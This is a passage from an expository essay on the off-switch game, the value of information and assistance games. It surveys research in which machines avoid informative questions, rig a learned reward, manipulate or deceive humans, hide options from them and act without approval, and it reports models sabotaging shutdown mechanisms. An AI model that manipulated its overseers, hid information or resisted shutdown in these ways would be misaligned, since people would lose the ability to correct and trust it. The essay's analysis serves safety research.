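which is negative when ε is above 1/7. Without watching, she can expect 0, so she should look away.

Neth proves that an agent with any doubt of this kind, however small, would prefer to decline free information in some possible choice, provided that the errors are unrelated to which act is actually best. An artificial agent has grounds for such doubt, because any physical system can malfunction.

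There is also a computational reason. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact updating is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Exact updating is therefore at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes the travelling salesperson problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate updating is NP-hard.

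These results concern the hardest cases, and revising a probability after a yes or a no can take as little as a single division. Neth's theorem also doesn't show that asking Harriet is a choice in which information is unwelcome. Suppose Harriet never errs, but the machine has a probability δ of misreading the evidence and doing the opposite of what she said. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, listening to her is worth 18 − 26δ, and booking outright is worth 10. The machine should listen unless δ is above about 31 per cent. For Neth's hotel, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. These are the same limits as for errors by Harriet, because the result is the same whichever of them makes the mistake.

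But this applies only to listening. If Harriet's ruling takes effect automatically, the machine has nothing to work out after she answers, so deferring is still worth 18 whatever δ is. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that an aversion to information affects deferring only if the machine makes its own choice after hearing her. A machine that doubts its own reasoning therefore has a reason to prefer her veto to her advice, and the off-switch theorem alone did not give it that reason.

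### Neth's dilemma

Neth sees a trade-off in attempts to prove that machines will defer. Strong assumptions, such as expected-utility maximization, certainty about updating and perfect access to human preferences, make proofs possible, but many real machines may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more machines but don't guarantee deference. Neth allows that some assumptions might be weak enough to cover real machines and still strong enough to guarantee deference, but thinks we know too little about future machines to say.

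One reply is that designers choose how a machine makes decisions, so they could build only expected-utility maximizers if risk-weighted utility or sets of probabilities make machines less likely to defer. Neth calls this reasonable but says it has a significant drawback, because many people dislike risk and ambiguity and may want machines acting for them to decide accordingly. A machine that books only on expected utility might accept gambles with Harriet's money that she would refuse.

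The drawback may be avoidable if inaction is safe, because a machine that shares the human's dislike of risk is then no more inclined to act without her. However, the reply doesn't address self-doubt. Designers can't choose to build a machine that never malfunctions, and a machine that was certain it never would might be wrong.

Neth also answers the objection that failures to defer might be very rare, arguing that a single failure could be irreversible and that people mislead others about their preferences too often for anyone to assume such failures are rare. This is a good reason to reject the word "provably", but it attributes most of the difficulty to humans. If Harriet never errs, asking has no downside and her ruling is binding, a machine needs only to prefer an option that is never worse in any state in order to defer. Risk-weighted machines and machines that follow gamma-maximin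 both meet this condition. The argument therefore needs only quite weak assumptions about the machine, but an extremely strong one about Harriet.

The incentive to defer usually fails where the value of information does. A cost lowers both by the same amount, and dislike of risk can lead a machine to avoid both a noisy forecast and a fallible human. Perfect information and an infallible human remain valuable under the same changes. This is evidence that deference depends on the older result about the value of information, though weaker evidence than the derivation, since two results can fail together because they share an assumption. Self-doubt is an exception because it can make free information harmful while leaving a binding ruling as valuable as before, since the machine benefits from having given up the choice.

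## What changes when the human and the machine reason about each other?

Unlike a weather forecast, Harriet's answers may depend on how the machine will use them, because she knows it will learn from them. The machine can also choose what to ask her and how to word the question. The classical theorem still covers most of this, provided the machine correctly models how she chooses her answers. It stops applying when asking a question changes what the machine is asking about.

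### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general model of a human and a machine that work together while only the human knows the goal. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action, a_H for the human and a_M for the machine. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ). The next state depends on the current state, the two actions and chance. The parameter θ represents what the human wants. It is drawn at the start from a prior that both players know and never changes, but only the human sees it.

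The machine's aim is therefore fixed, although it doesn't know exactly what the aim requires. If it learns from watching her that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for her, not start wanting coffee itself. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell counts the off-switch game as an example of this kind of game. In the off-switch game, θ is U, the plan's value to her.

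Games between partners with different private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. This one is easier because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. A hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except θ could, in each round, give the machine an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. When the human acts, the coordinator can use her action and the rule to update the probabilities of θ by Bayes' rule. This turns the game into a POMDP, the single-agent planning problem that Boutilier used for choosing questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match any pair of strategies in the original game. The best machine therefore needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

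The planning problem can still be very large. With three possible actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from in each round. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

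For the coordinator, the human's action is an ordinary observation with known error rates, so the classical theorem applies. But the coordinator is imaginary, and the reduction assumes that the human and the machine can agree on their strategies before the human learns what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human in this way.

### Why she should teach

In their main example, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The machine watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

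Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine will conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own turn, but the machine will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the machine's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

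| What the machine learns from | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| A human who thinks only of her own turn | 69 |
| A human who teaches | 69.27 |
| Seeing θ itself | 69.28 |

Most of the gain is the ordinary value of information from watching the human. Teaching adds little on average because it matters only when she is close to indifferent, but it recovers nearly all of the gain that watching misses.

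If the human knows how the machine will respond, the option to teach it can't lower her expected reward, because she can still act as if it weren't watching. This is the argument behind the classical value-of-information theorem, applied to the person who provides the information instead of the person who receives it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of human in a simulation. For the first half of each game, the simulated human steered around a grid while the machine watched. Then the machine started from a random square and steered itself. The reward in each square depended on 3 or 10 features, weighted by θ, and the group drew 500 random values of θ for each condition. An "expert" human, who collected as much reward as possible, went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the machine learned little beyond where that area was. A teaching human gave up some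 reward to follow a path that better represented θ. In the paper's illustration, this path visited both good areas.

The machine did better after watching the teacher on all three of the group's measures: how much reward it lost by not knowing θ, how accurately it inferred the rewards, and how closely the behaviour implied by those inferred rewards matched the right behaviour. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962, p < 0.0001). However, no people took part, and the simulated teacher was given the machine's method for interpreting its path.

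In a follow-up, the group varied how rational the machine expected the human to be. The machine lost least when it expected an intermediate level of rationality. A machine that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path, while for one that expects perfection, many values of θ predict the same path, so the human can't show it which value is right. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the human also taught, and the machine got more for her when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

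### Which parts the theorem covers

Harriet's ruling is evidence about the machine's own plan, which sounds circular but causes no difficulty. Whether the hotel would suit her is a fact that doesn't depend on whether the machine asks. The photographer could just as well phone a friend in the country town and ask, "Would I be glad if I came?" (Waiting for an answer can also tell Harriet something, if the machine knows things that she doesn't.)

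She may choose her answer based on what the machine will infer from it, which matters more. Suppose she has ten more trips to make, and the machine will apply her answer about tonight's hotel to the whole chain. Tonight's hotel is worth 2 to her, but the chain's other hotels are worth −3 each. Saying yes would leave her with 2 − 30 = −28, compared with 0 for saying no, so she should refuse tonight's hotel even though it is good for her.

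In the off-switch game, a rational human allows a plan whenever U is zero or more. This example shows that the rule is rational only if her decision has no later consequences. A machine that assumes she follows the rule will wrongly conclude from her refusal that tonight's hotel is bad for her, whereas one that understands why she refused will learn only that the chain is bad for her.

The classical theorem applies to either kind of human once her strategy is fixed, because the proof uses only P(e | s), the probability of each answer in each state. The theorem takes these probabilities as given, whereas here they depend partly on what she expects the machine to do with her answers. The machine can still ignore an answer it has received, but she would have no reason to teach it anything if she knew that it ignored her answers. We therefore need game theory as well as the theorem to predict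 her answers.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell says that standard methods of inferring goals from behaviour assume that the person doesn't know the machine is watching. But telling a machine what you want makes sense only if you expect it to affect what the machine does later. He adds that people can't adopt whatever strategy would be ideal for the machine, since biology and upbringing limit how they behave.

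### Does she have a reason to lie?

Benavoli and colleagues treat the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Harriet's message lists her choices between pairs of options, and the machine uses it to estimate her utilities. The game then proceeds like the off-switch game, so Harriet makes the final choice if the machine defers, a step that ordinary signalling games don't have.

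They conclude that an honest message is always best for Harriet, because the machine is trying to maximize her payoff. Dessein's expert had a reason to exaggerate only because he wanted a larger budget than the manager did. The conclusion is easy to check for a given plan if Harriet never errs and messages are free. After an honest message, the machine can do no better than defer, and her ruling then gets her the better of the two options, so a lie could not help her.

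However, "always" is too strong for assistance games in general. A shared goal removes the human's reason to steer the machine towards a worse action, but it doesn't ensure that what she tells it is literally true. The human with θ = 0.49 preferred two staples but made one of each. A machine that took this choice literally would wrongly conclude that θ was exactly 0.5, and she would gain 4.08 overall from the mistake. She had only three possible messages and chose the one that would lead to the best action.

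Benavoli and colleagues also mention an exception. Suppose Harriet really prefers one option but knows that temporary confusion will make her choose the other. They say she then does best to mislead the machine into agreeing with her confused choice. But this makes her worse off by her real utilities, so the exception holds only if the outcome is judged by her confused preference.

### Choosing what to ask

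The machine's choice of what to propose affects the evidence it receives. Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules for choosing a proposal. Their "natural" rule picks the plan with the highest expected value of max(U, 0), which is what deferring is worth if the human never errs. Their "corporate" rule picks the plan she is most likely to accept.

Suppose the machine can propose either the hotel, worth between −40 and 60 to Harriet, or a guesthouse that it knows is worth between 1 and 3. She would accept the hotel 60 per cent of the time, and proposing it is worth 18 on average. She would always accept the guesthouse, which is worth 2 on average. The machine proposes the hotel under the natural rule and the guesthouse under the corporate rule. Benavoli and colleagues explain the name "corporate" by noting that the rule leads to many messages over repeated use, and that companies that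 charge by use profit from frequent interaction.

The off-switch theorem doesn't help to choose between these proposals, because deferring is at least as good as acting alone with either one. The value of information does help, and Chajewska and colleagues used it in the same way to choose which questions to ask patients. Choosing among questions is part of the classical theory as long as the choice doesn't affect whether the answers are true.

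In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) lists ways a machine could steer the answers it gets from people. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous terms or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

Suppose first that the machine has a sales pitch so persuasive that Harriet always says yes. Her answer then carries no information, and the outcome is the same as if the machine had booked without asking. The machine gains from the pitch exactly when it would gain from bypassing her. If she errs 2 per cent of the time, the machine should ask honestly about the first hotel, worth between −40 and 60, but use the pitch for Neth's, worth between −10 and 90.

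Russell and his coauthors expected that the machine would have no incentive to mislead Harriet. This is therefore correct for the first hotel and this particular pitch, but not for Neth's hotel. Even for the first hotel, a subtler pitch could be better than an honest question. If it cut her wrong refusals from 2 to 1 per cent and raised her wrong approvals from 2 to 3 per cent, asking would be worth about 0.1 more, because the hotels she would wrongly refuse matter more on average than the ones she would wrongly accept. If she never erred, no pitch could improve on an honest question.

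### Learning that a machine can rig

So far, what Harriet wants has been a fact that the machine is trying to discover. The machine has a much stronger incentive to manipulate her if its objective is instead whatever she ends up telling it.

Armstrong illustrates this with a machine that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths and thinks each equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and has no idea what the answer will be, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

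Now suppose the machine knows the answer will be "cake". A Bayesian learner would already be certain that cakes are what matters, and would bake one. But if the machine's values change only when it hears the answer, asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. Even a machine that can't predict the answer will avoid asking if it uses its present values to judge what it would do afterwards.

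Armstrong proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability that the machine expects, on average, to assign to any set of values. This rule alone is not enough. Suppose the machine thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to produce, and will soon learn which is easier. It can produce three of the easier one or one of the other. If it also expects to be told that the harder one is right, its expected utility falls from 1.5 to 1, so it has an incentive to avoid being told. The rule permits this because the machine still expects, on average, to give cakes and deaths equal probability. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact as well.

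Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two definitions. A learning process is *riggable* if the machine's choice of actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the machine can discover but not choose. Write h for everything the machine has done and seen, and μ for a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if, for every reward function R,

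P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The machine's actions can affect how much it learns about the environment μ, but they don't affect P(R | μ), the probability that R is the right reward given that environment. Armstrong and colleagues compare this kind of learning to Bayesian updating.

In the experiment, a machine in a small grid plays a child choosing a career. Collecting money is worth 10 if the child should be a banker, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if the child should be a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the total. The machine adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it gives both careers half weight. The experimenters treat the mother's answer as correct. They compare this machine with one whose objective is the career the mother would recommend, whether or not it asks her.

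| What the parents would say | What the first machine does | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Reward of the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor, and the machine knows | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the machine knows | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Either could say either, with equal probability | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

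In the first row, the machine refuses free information because that information would make its objective harder to satisfy. In the second row, it takes a detour to hear an answer it already knows. The classical theorem rules out both behaviors for a machine with a fixed objective, but here the observation changes the objective.

The process in the third row is not riggable. Each career is equally likely whichever parent the machine asks, so the machine can't shift the average. But it can still choose the more convenient parent over the one whose answer is correct. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

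By these definitions, learning in an assistance game is uninfluenceable, because θ is fixed before the machine acts. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make other learning processes uninfluenceable. Suppose you tell a machine to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can write its own, but it gains nothing by doing so if you instead tell it to maximize the reward that the person *would have* written had you never switched it on.

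However, they add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Builders can prevent rigging by fixing in advance what counts as evidence of human preferences, but then they can't correct the process later if they got it wrong. Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the machine for any change in its objective, so that it expects no gain or loss from the change. The machine then has no reason to manipulate the process, but it also has no reason to seek correction.

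### Proposals that change what she wants

A fixed θ also rules out the common case in which an offer changes a person's preferences. Suppose Harriet would have been happier at home, and the hotel is worth −10 to her. The machine describes the spa, she starts to want it, and the hotel is now worth 15 to her, so she says yes.

If her later preferences count, her answer was correct and the machine has done well. But the machine then has an incentive to make proposals that give her easily satisfied tastes, which is rigging again. If her earlier preferences count, the machine has no such incentive, but deferring to her has left her 10 worse off than dropping the plan would have. She reported her later preferences honestly and accurately, but they were the wrong ones to report. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because its proof assumes that U is the same whether or not the machine asks.

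The envelope trick is to use the preferences she would have had if the machine had never mentioned the hotel. The machine then can't influence the objective, but her ruling is weaker evidence because she gives it after the machine makes its proposal. Hadfield-Menell acknowledges in the AXRP interview that the real problem involves many people and rewards that change over time, neither of which is in the 2016 model.

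### An assistant in Minecraft

Most early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has never seen the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

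The work first required a model of the human. Models that assumed people were nearly optimal predicted real players badly and built houses much too fast. The best models combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Once the human model is fixed, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for the assistant alone.

PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, did poorly because early guesses were mostly wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the group warns that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by preventing the human from acting. AssistanceZero learns to predict both the hidden plan and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible future moves, much as the program AlphaZero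 does in chess.

The group compared it with two assistants that used methods borrowed from language models. One predicted what a human builder would do next, and the other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives averages for games with the simulated human.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
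| Predicts the human | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest itself. It used the correction as evidence about the goal, as Russell argues a machine should.

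This shows that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals. It doesn't test deference, because the assistant never had to choose whether to ask permission before acting and had no off switch to protect. Fixing the human model also removes most of the mutual reasoning. The simulated human doesn't adapt its strategy to a particular assistant, although half of the recorded sessions had a human helper.

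*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a newer assistant that explicitly combines assistance games and the value of information. It uses the value of information to decide whether to ask a user what a request means, and accounts for the burden of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong help. Like Laidlaw's group, its designers fix a model of the user and solve the resulting POMDP.

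### Are language models built this way?

The published methods for training deployed language models do not follow this principle. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant approach as training on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on people's ratings of the model's answers. They argue that the last stage doesn't encourage a model to remain uncertain about what a user wants, and discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. People can also mistakenly approve of unhelpful answers, which gives the model an incentive to deceive them. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model through an assistance game instead, but leave the training itself for future work.

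*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists a wider range of training signals, including critiques, automatic checkers and other models acting as teachers. In its general formulation, training uses these signals to improve the model's behaviour, without requiring the model to treat its user's preferences as unknown or calculate the value of asking a question. A model trained this way may still ask good questions, but the off-switch theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

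Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions priority over every other task. They cite experiments in which models including GPT-5 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. These results are a good reason to worry about those models, but they are not evidence against the theorem, because training did not give the models the objective that the theorem assumes.

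## What happens when the machine knows things the human does not?

If the machine knows something Harriet doesn't, it can sometimes serve her best by acting without her, even if she is perfectly rational and asking is free. This couldn't happen in the original off-switch game, because only she had private information.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original game, and both sides know the rules. The researchers look for the best pair of strategies the two sides could have agreed on before either saw anything.

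### Running code without asking

Suppose Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that would delete the files. It is equally likely to be old-style code, written for 1.0, or new-style code, written for 2.0, and only the machine knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

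| Harriet's version | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the machine always asks, Harriet learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

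The machine could instead run old-style code without asking and ask only about new-style code. Harriet gives the same answers as before, but old-style code now runs on both versions, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of strategies does as well.

The machine gains by bypassing her when it has old-style code, because she would stop it on version 1.0, where that code works, and allow it on version 2.0, where the code fails. With old-style code, the machine can therefore expect −0.5 from deferring and 1 from acting. With new-style code, it can expect 2.5 from deferring and 0 from acting. She makes the best rulings she can with her own information, but given what the machine knows, she is as unreliable as a human who makes mistakes.

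They could do better still by talking. If the machine told her which kind of code it had and always asked her, she would decide correctly in all four cases, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But the payoff would also be 2 if she told the machine her version and it decided alone.

### Who can be given the decision?

Garber and colleagues call one side's observations *redundant* if they add nothing to what the other side already knows about the situation. If the machine's observations are redundant, always asking is one of its best strategies, because Harriet is better informed and can make the decision. The machine never needs to ask if Harriet's observations are redundant, since it can then make the decision itself.

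The better-informed side doesn't have to know everything, or even exactly what the other side has seen. Suppose Harriet has read an inspector's report on a hotel and the machine has only a blurred copy. She can't tell which words the machine can make out, but nothing in its copy could improve her decision.

The original off-switch theorem is a special case in which the machine has seen nothing that Harriet doesn't know, so its observations are redundant and it can always defer. The result also applies in reverse. The machine had a reason to ask Harriet when only she knew about the building work under the hotel's windows, but it has no need to ask if only the machine knows about it and also knows her tastes exactly.

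### The classical theorem for two

Between these extremes, each side knows something useful that the other doesn't. Under the right definition of "better", better information still can't lower the best payoff the two can achieve together.

The definition uses *garbling*, which means adding noise to an observation. One arrangement of information is more informative than another if adding noise to each side's observations separately would turn the first into the second. (The two sides may also share a random signal, such as a coin toss, that is unrelated to the situation.) The pair can do at least as well with the more informative arrangement, because each side could add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse information. This is the same argument as the photographer being able to ignore the forecast, applied to two people.

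Garber and colleagues take the result from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which compares the signals that players with a shared goal might receive before they play. Economists had studied this setting since the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing *team theory*, the study of groups whose members want the same thing but have different information, such as the branches of a firm that each know only their local market. Garber and colleagues also cite Blackwell's work from the early 1950s and a 1968 paper by Marschak and Miyasawa as sources for how they compare information.

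The noise has to be separate because a process that mixes the two sides' observations can destroy information and still raise the payoff. Suppose there are two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and Harriet sees one while the machine sees the other. The plan is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. The best average payoff they can get is 3/4. If Harriet instead sees only whether the numbers differ, and the machine sees nothing, they know less between them, because even together they could not say what the numbers are. But the payoff rises to 1, because the machine can always ask Harriet and she will always be right.

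Garber and colleagues also state the converse, that one arrangement is at least as good as another in every off-switch game *only* if it is more informative. This is too strong, because Lehrer and colleagues allow games with any number of options, whereas an off-switch game has only two outcomes, the plan going ahead or not. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and one signal reveals the true state half the time and is otherwise blank. A second signal always names one state as false, and is right about 87 per cent of the time. The first signal is at least as good for any yes-or-no decision. But the second is better for somebody who has to rule out one of the three states, so it can't be a garbled version of the first.

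The shared goal matters more than this technicality. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender whose assistant privately tells her the true state. An attacker who expects this chooses a different attack, and the defender is worse off on average than she would be without the assistant.

### Better information, fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show that giving Harriet more information can make the machine ask her less often, even though it was her ignorance of the code that made the machine bypass her. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code is compatible with 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code with 1.1 and 2.0.

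| Harriet's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that Harriet can see only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then worth −3/4 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The machine's best strategy is to ask about both types of code, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the human can now see the full version number, the machine's best strategy is to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B.

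| What Harriet sees | Payoff if the machine always asks | Payoff if it asks only about type B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 5/6 |
| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

Her new information makes her a better judge of type B code and a worse judge of type A. Once she knows she is on version 1.1, she will say yes, because type B code would gain more there than type A code would lose, but this is a mistake if the code is type A. Running type A code at once is worth 2/3 on average. Asking her first was worth 1 when she knew only the first digit, but now it is worth only 1/3.

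Making the machine less informed can also make it ask less. In another example, the machine can try to fix all the bugs in a program. If there are few, some or many bugs, this is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. All six cases are equally likely, and only the programmer knows her skill. A machine that can tell the three levels apart should ask her if there are few or some bugs and go ahead without asking if there are many. The bugs then get fixed exactly when that is good for her, and the average payoff is 11/6. A machine that can't tell "some" from "many" should ask only if there are few bugs, and the average payoff is 5/3. It asks a third of the time instead of two thirds, so a designer who kept it ignorant to make it defer more would make it defer less and lower the payoff.

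Garber and colleagues explain that new information changes which sets of cases the pair can single out for the plan. Reaching the best of the new sets may take more or fewer questions. They leave open how often this happens outside examples built to show that it can.

Letting the machine send messages also has uneven effects on how often it asks. A message can't lower the best payoff, because Harriet can ignore it, and if the machine can report everything it has seen, always asking is one of its best strategies. But having too few possible messages can make it ask less. In one example, the machine can be in one of three situations, two of them rare. With no messages, it always asks, and the payoff is 7.5. With two, it can tell Harriet which rare situation it is in and act alone in the common one, which raises the payoff to 9.75. With three, it can go back to always asking, and the payoff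 rises to 10.25.

The printed example doesn't quite prove the point, because with two messages the machine could also get 9.75 by always asking and using one message for both the common situation and one of the rare ones. Slightly raising one of the payoffs makes acting alone strictly better.

### What a question reveals

If a machine asks only in some situations, Harriet learns something when it does. In the first file-deletion game, she can infer from the question that the code is new-style. Garber and colleagues therefore describe waiting as an implicit message from the machine to the human.

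Harriet would give the same answers in that game without the inference, but she needs it in the game with two numbers. The machine's best strategy there is to act when its number is 1 and ask when its number is 2. When it asks, Harriet can infer that its number is 2, so she allows the plan only if hers is 1. If she ignored that it had asked, she would value the plan at 1/2 whichever number she saw and would always say yes. The payoff would then fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

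Better information can harm a human who ignores this evidence. In the next example, the machine knows whether the plan is type A or type B, and the human may know which of three conditions holds. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Condition | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can see only whether condition 3 holds. If it doesn't, the plan is worth 1/4 on average, so she allows it. Knowing this, the machine asks about plan A and switches itself off if it has plan B, which gives a payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. Now suppose she can see exactly which condition holds. In condition 2 the plan is worth −1/2 on average, so she refuses it. The machine can then do no better than ask about both plans, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

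If she understood that the machine would ask only about plan A, she would agree in condition 2 and the payoff would stay at 1/2. The payoff falls because she doesn't update on part of her evidence, the fact that the machine asked. Giving the *machine* better information can't lower the payoff, even with this human, because her strategy is fixed and the classical theorem applies.

Garber and colleagues think this human may be more realistic than one who works out the machine's strategy. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about other players. They also find that a machine may still ask her less when she knows more or it knows less. In the examples with three versions and with bugs, she would give the same rulings whether or not she drew an inference from being asked, so the implicit message can't fully explain the lost deference.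 The more basic problem is that she must give one ruling for several cases she can't tell apart.

A human who doesn't take the machine's question as a warning may also allow a plan that the machine knows is dangerous. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which its supervisor can't see. Pulling out the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her approval goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

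If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it when it asked. The robot is unsure how much she minds accidents, and puts the chance that she would want to stop it at 50 per cent. Even so, agreeing on this signal would be worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. Over repeated rounds, she could also learn what the robot's questions mean, or learn to distrust its plans by watching shelves collapse. However, Tong's robot can't drop the plan on its own, as the machine in the off-switch game can.

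### Hiding things from the human

A machine that can't tell Harriet what it knows may be able to change what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever interfere with her observations. The paper defines interference as giving her a less informative view of the world when the assistant could have given her a more informative one with the same practical effects.

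In the main example, a human asks her assistant, a machine, for a list of the available versions of some software and installs one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work.

If she knows the assistant's strategy, the shortened list gives her more information than the full one, because she can infer that every version on it is compatible. Hiding part of the list therefore only seems to destroy information and contradict the classical theorem. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's strategy *as a whole* doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. Their proof extends the classical argument: she gets the more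 informative view and can add the noise herself. If the assistant has no private information, or can freely tell her what it knows, it doesn't need to hide anything.

A second reason to interfere is to find out what she wants. Suppose she strongly prefers one of two kinds of computer, but both computers on offer are the same kind, so her choice won't reveal which kind she prefers. An assistant that must later choose for her could gain by falsely describing one of them as the other kind and watching which she picks. Russell, a co-author of the paper, had expected that a machine would have no incentive to mislead a human about her own preferences, but this assistant gains by misleading her about the computers. The incentive disappears if she can tell it what she prefers.

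The third reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual reveals the exact values, and a short summary reveals only which setting is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets about 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. She does worse with the manual because it sometimes shows her that the two values are close, which makes her more likely to choose the worse setting.

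Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The shopper could see one number for each product, and the assistant could see the other number for some products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the shopper's average payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding the products that looked worst. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant's best strategy was to hide four of the five products and so make the choice itself.

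### Payoffs and deference

The value of information explains the payoffs in these games, but it doesn't predict how often the machine will defer. In the first file-deletion game, pooling their information was worth the same to Harriet, with a payoff of 2, whether the machine described the code and always deferred to her or she gave it her version number and it never deferred.

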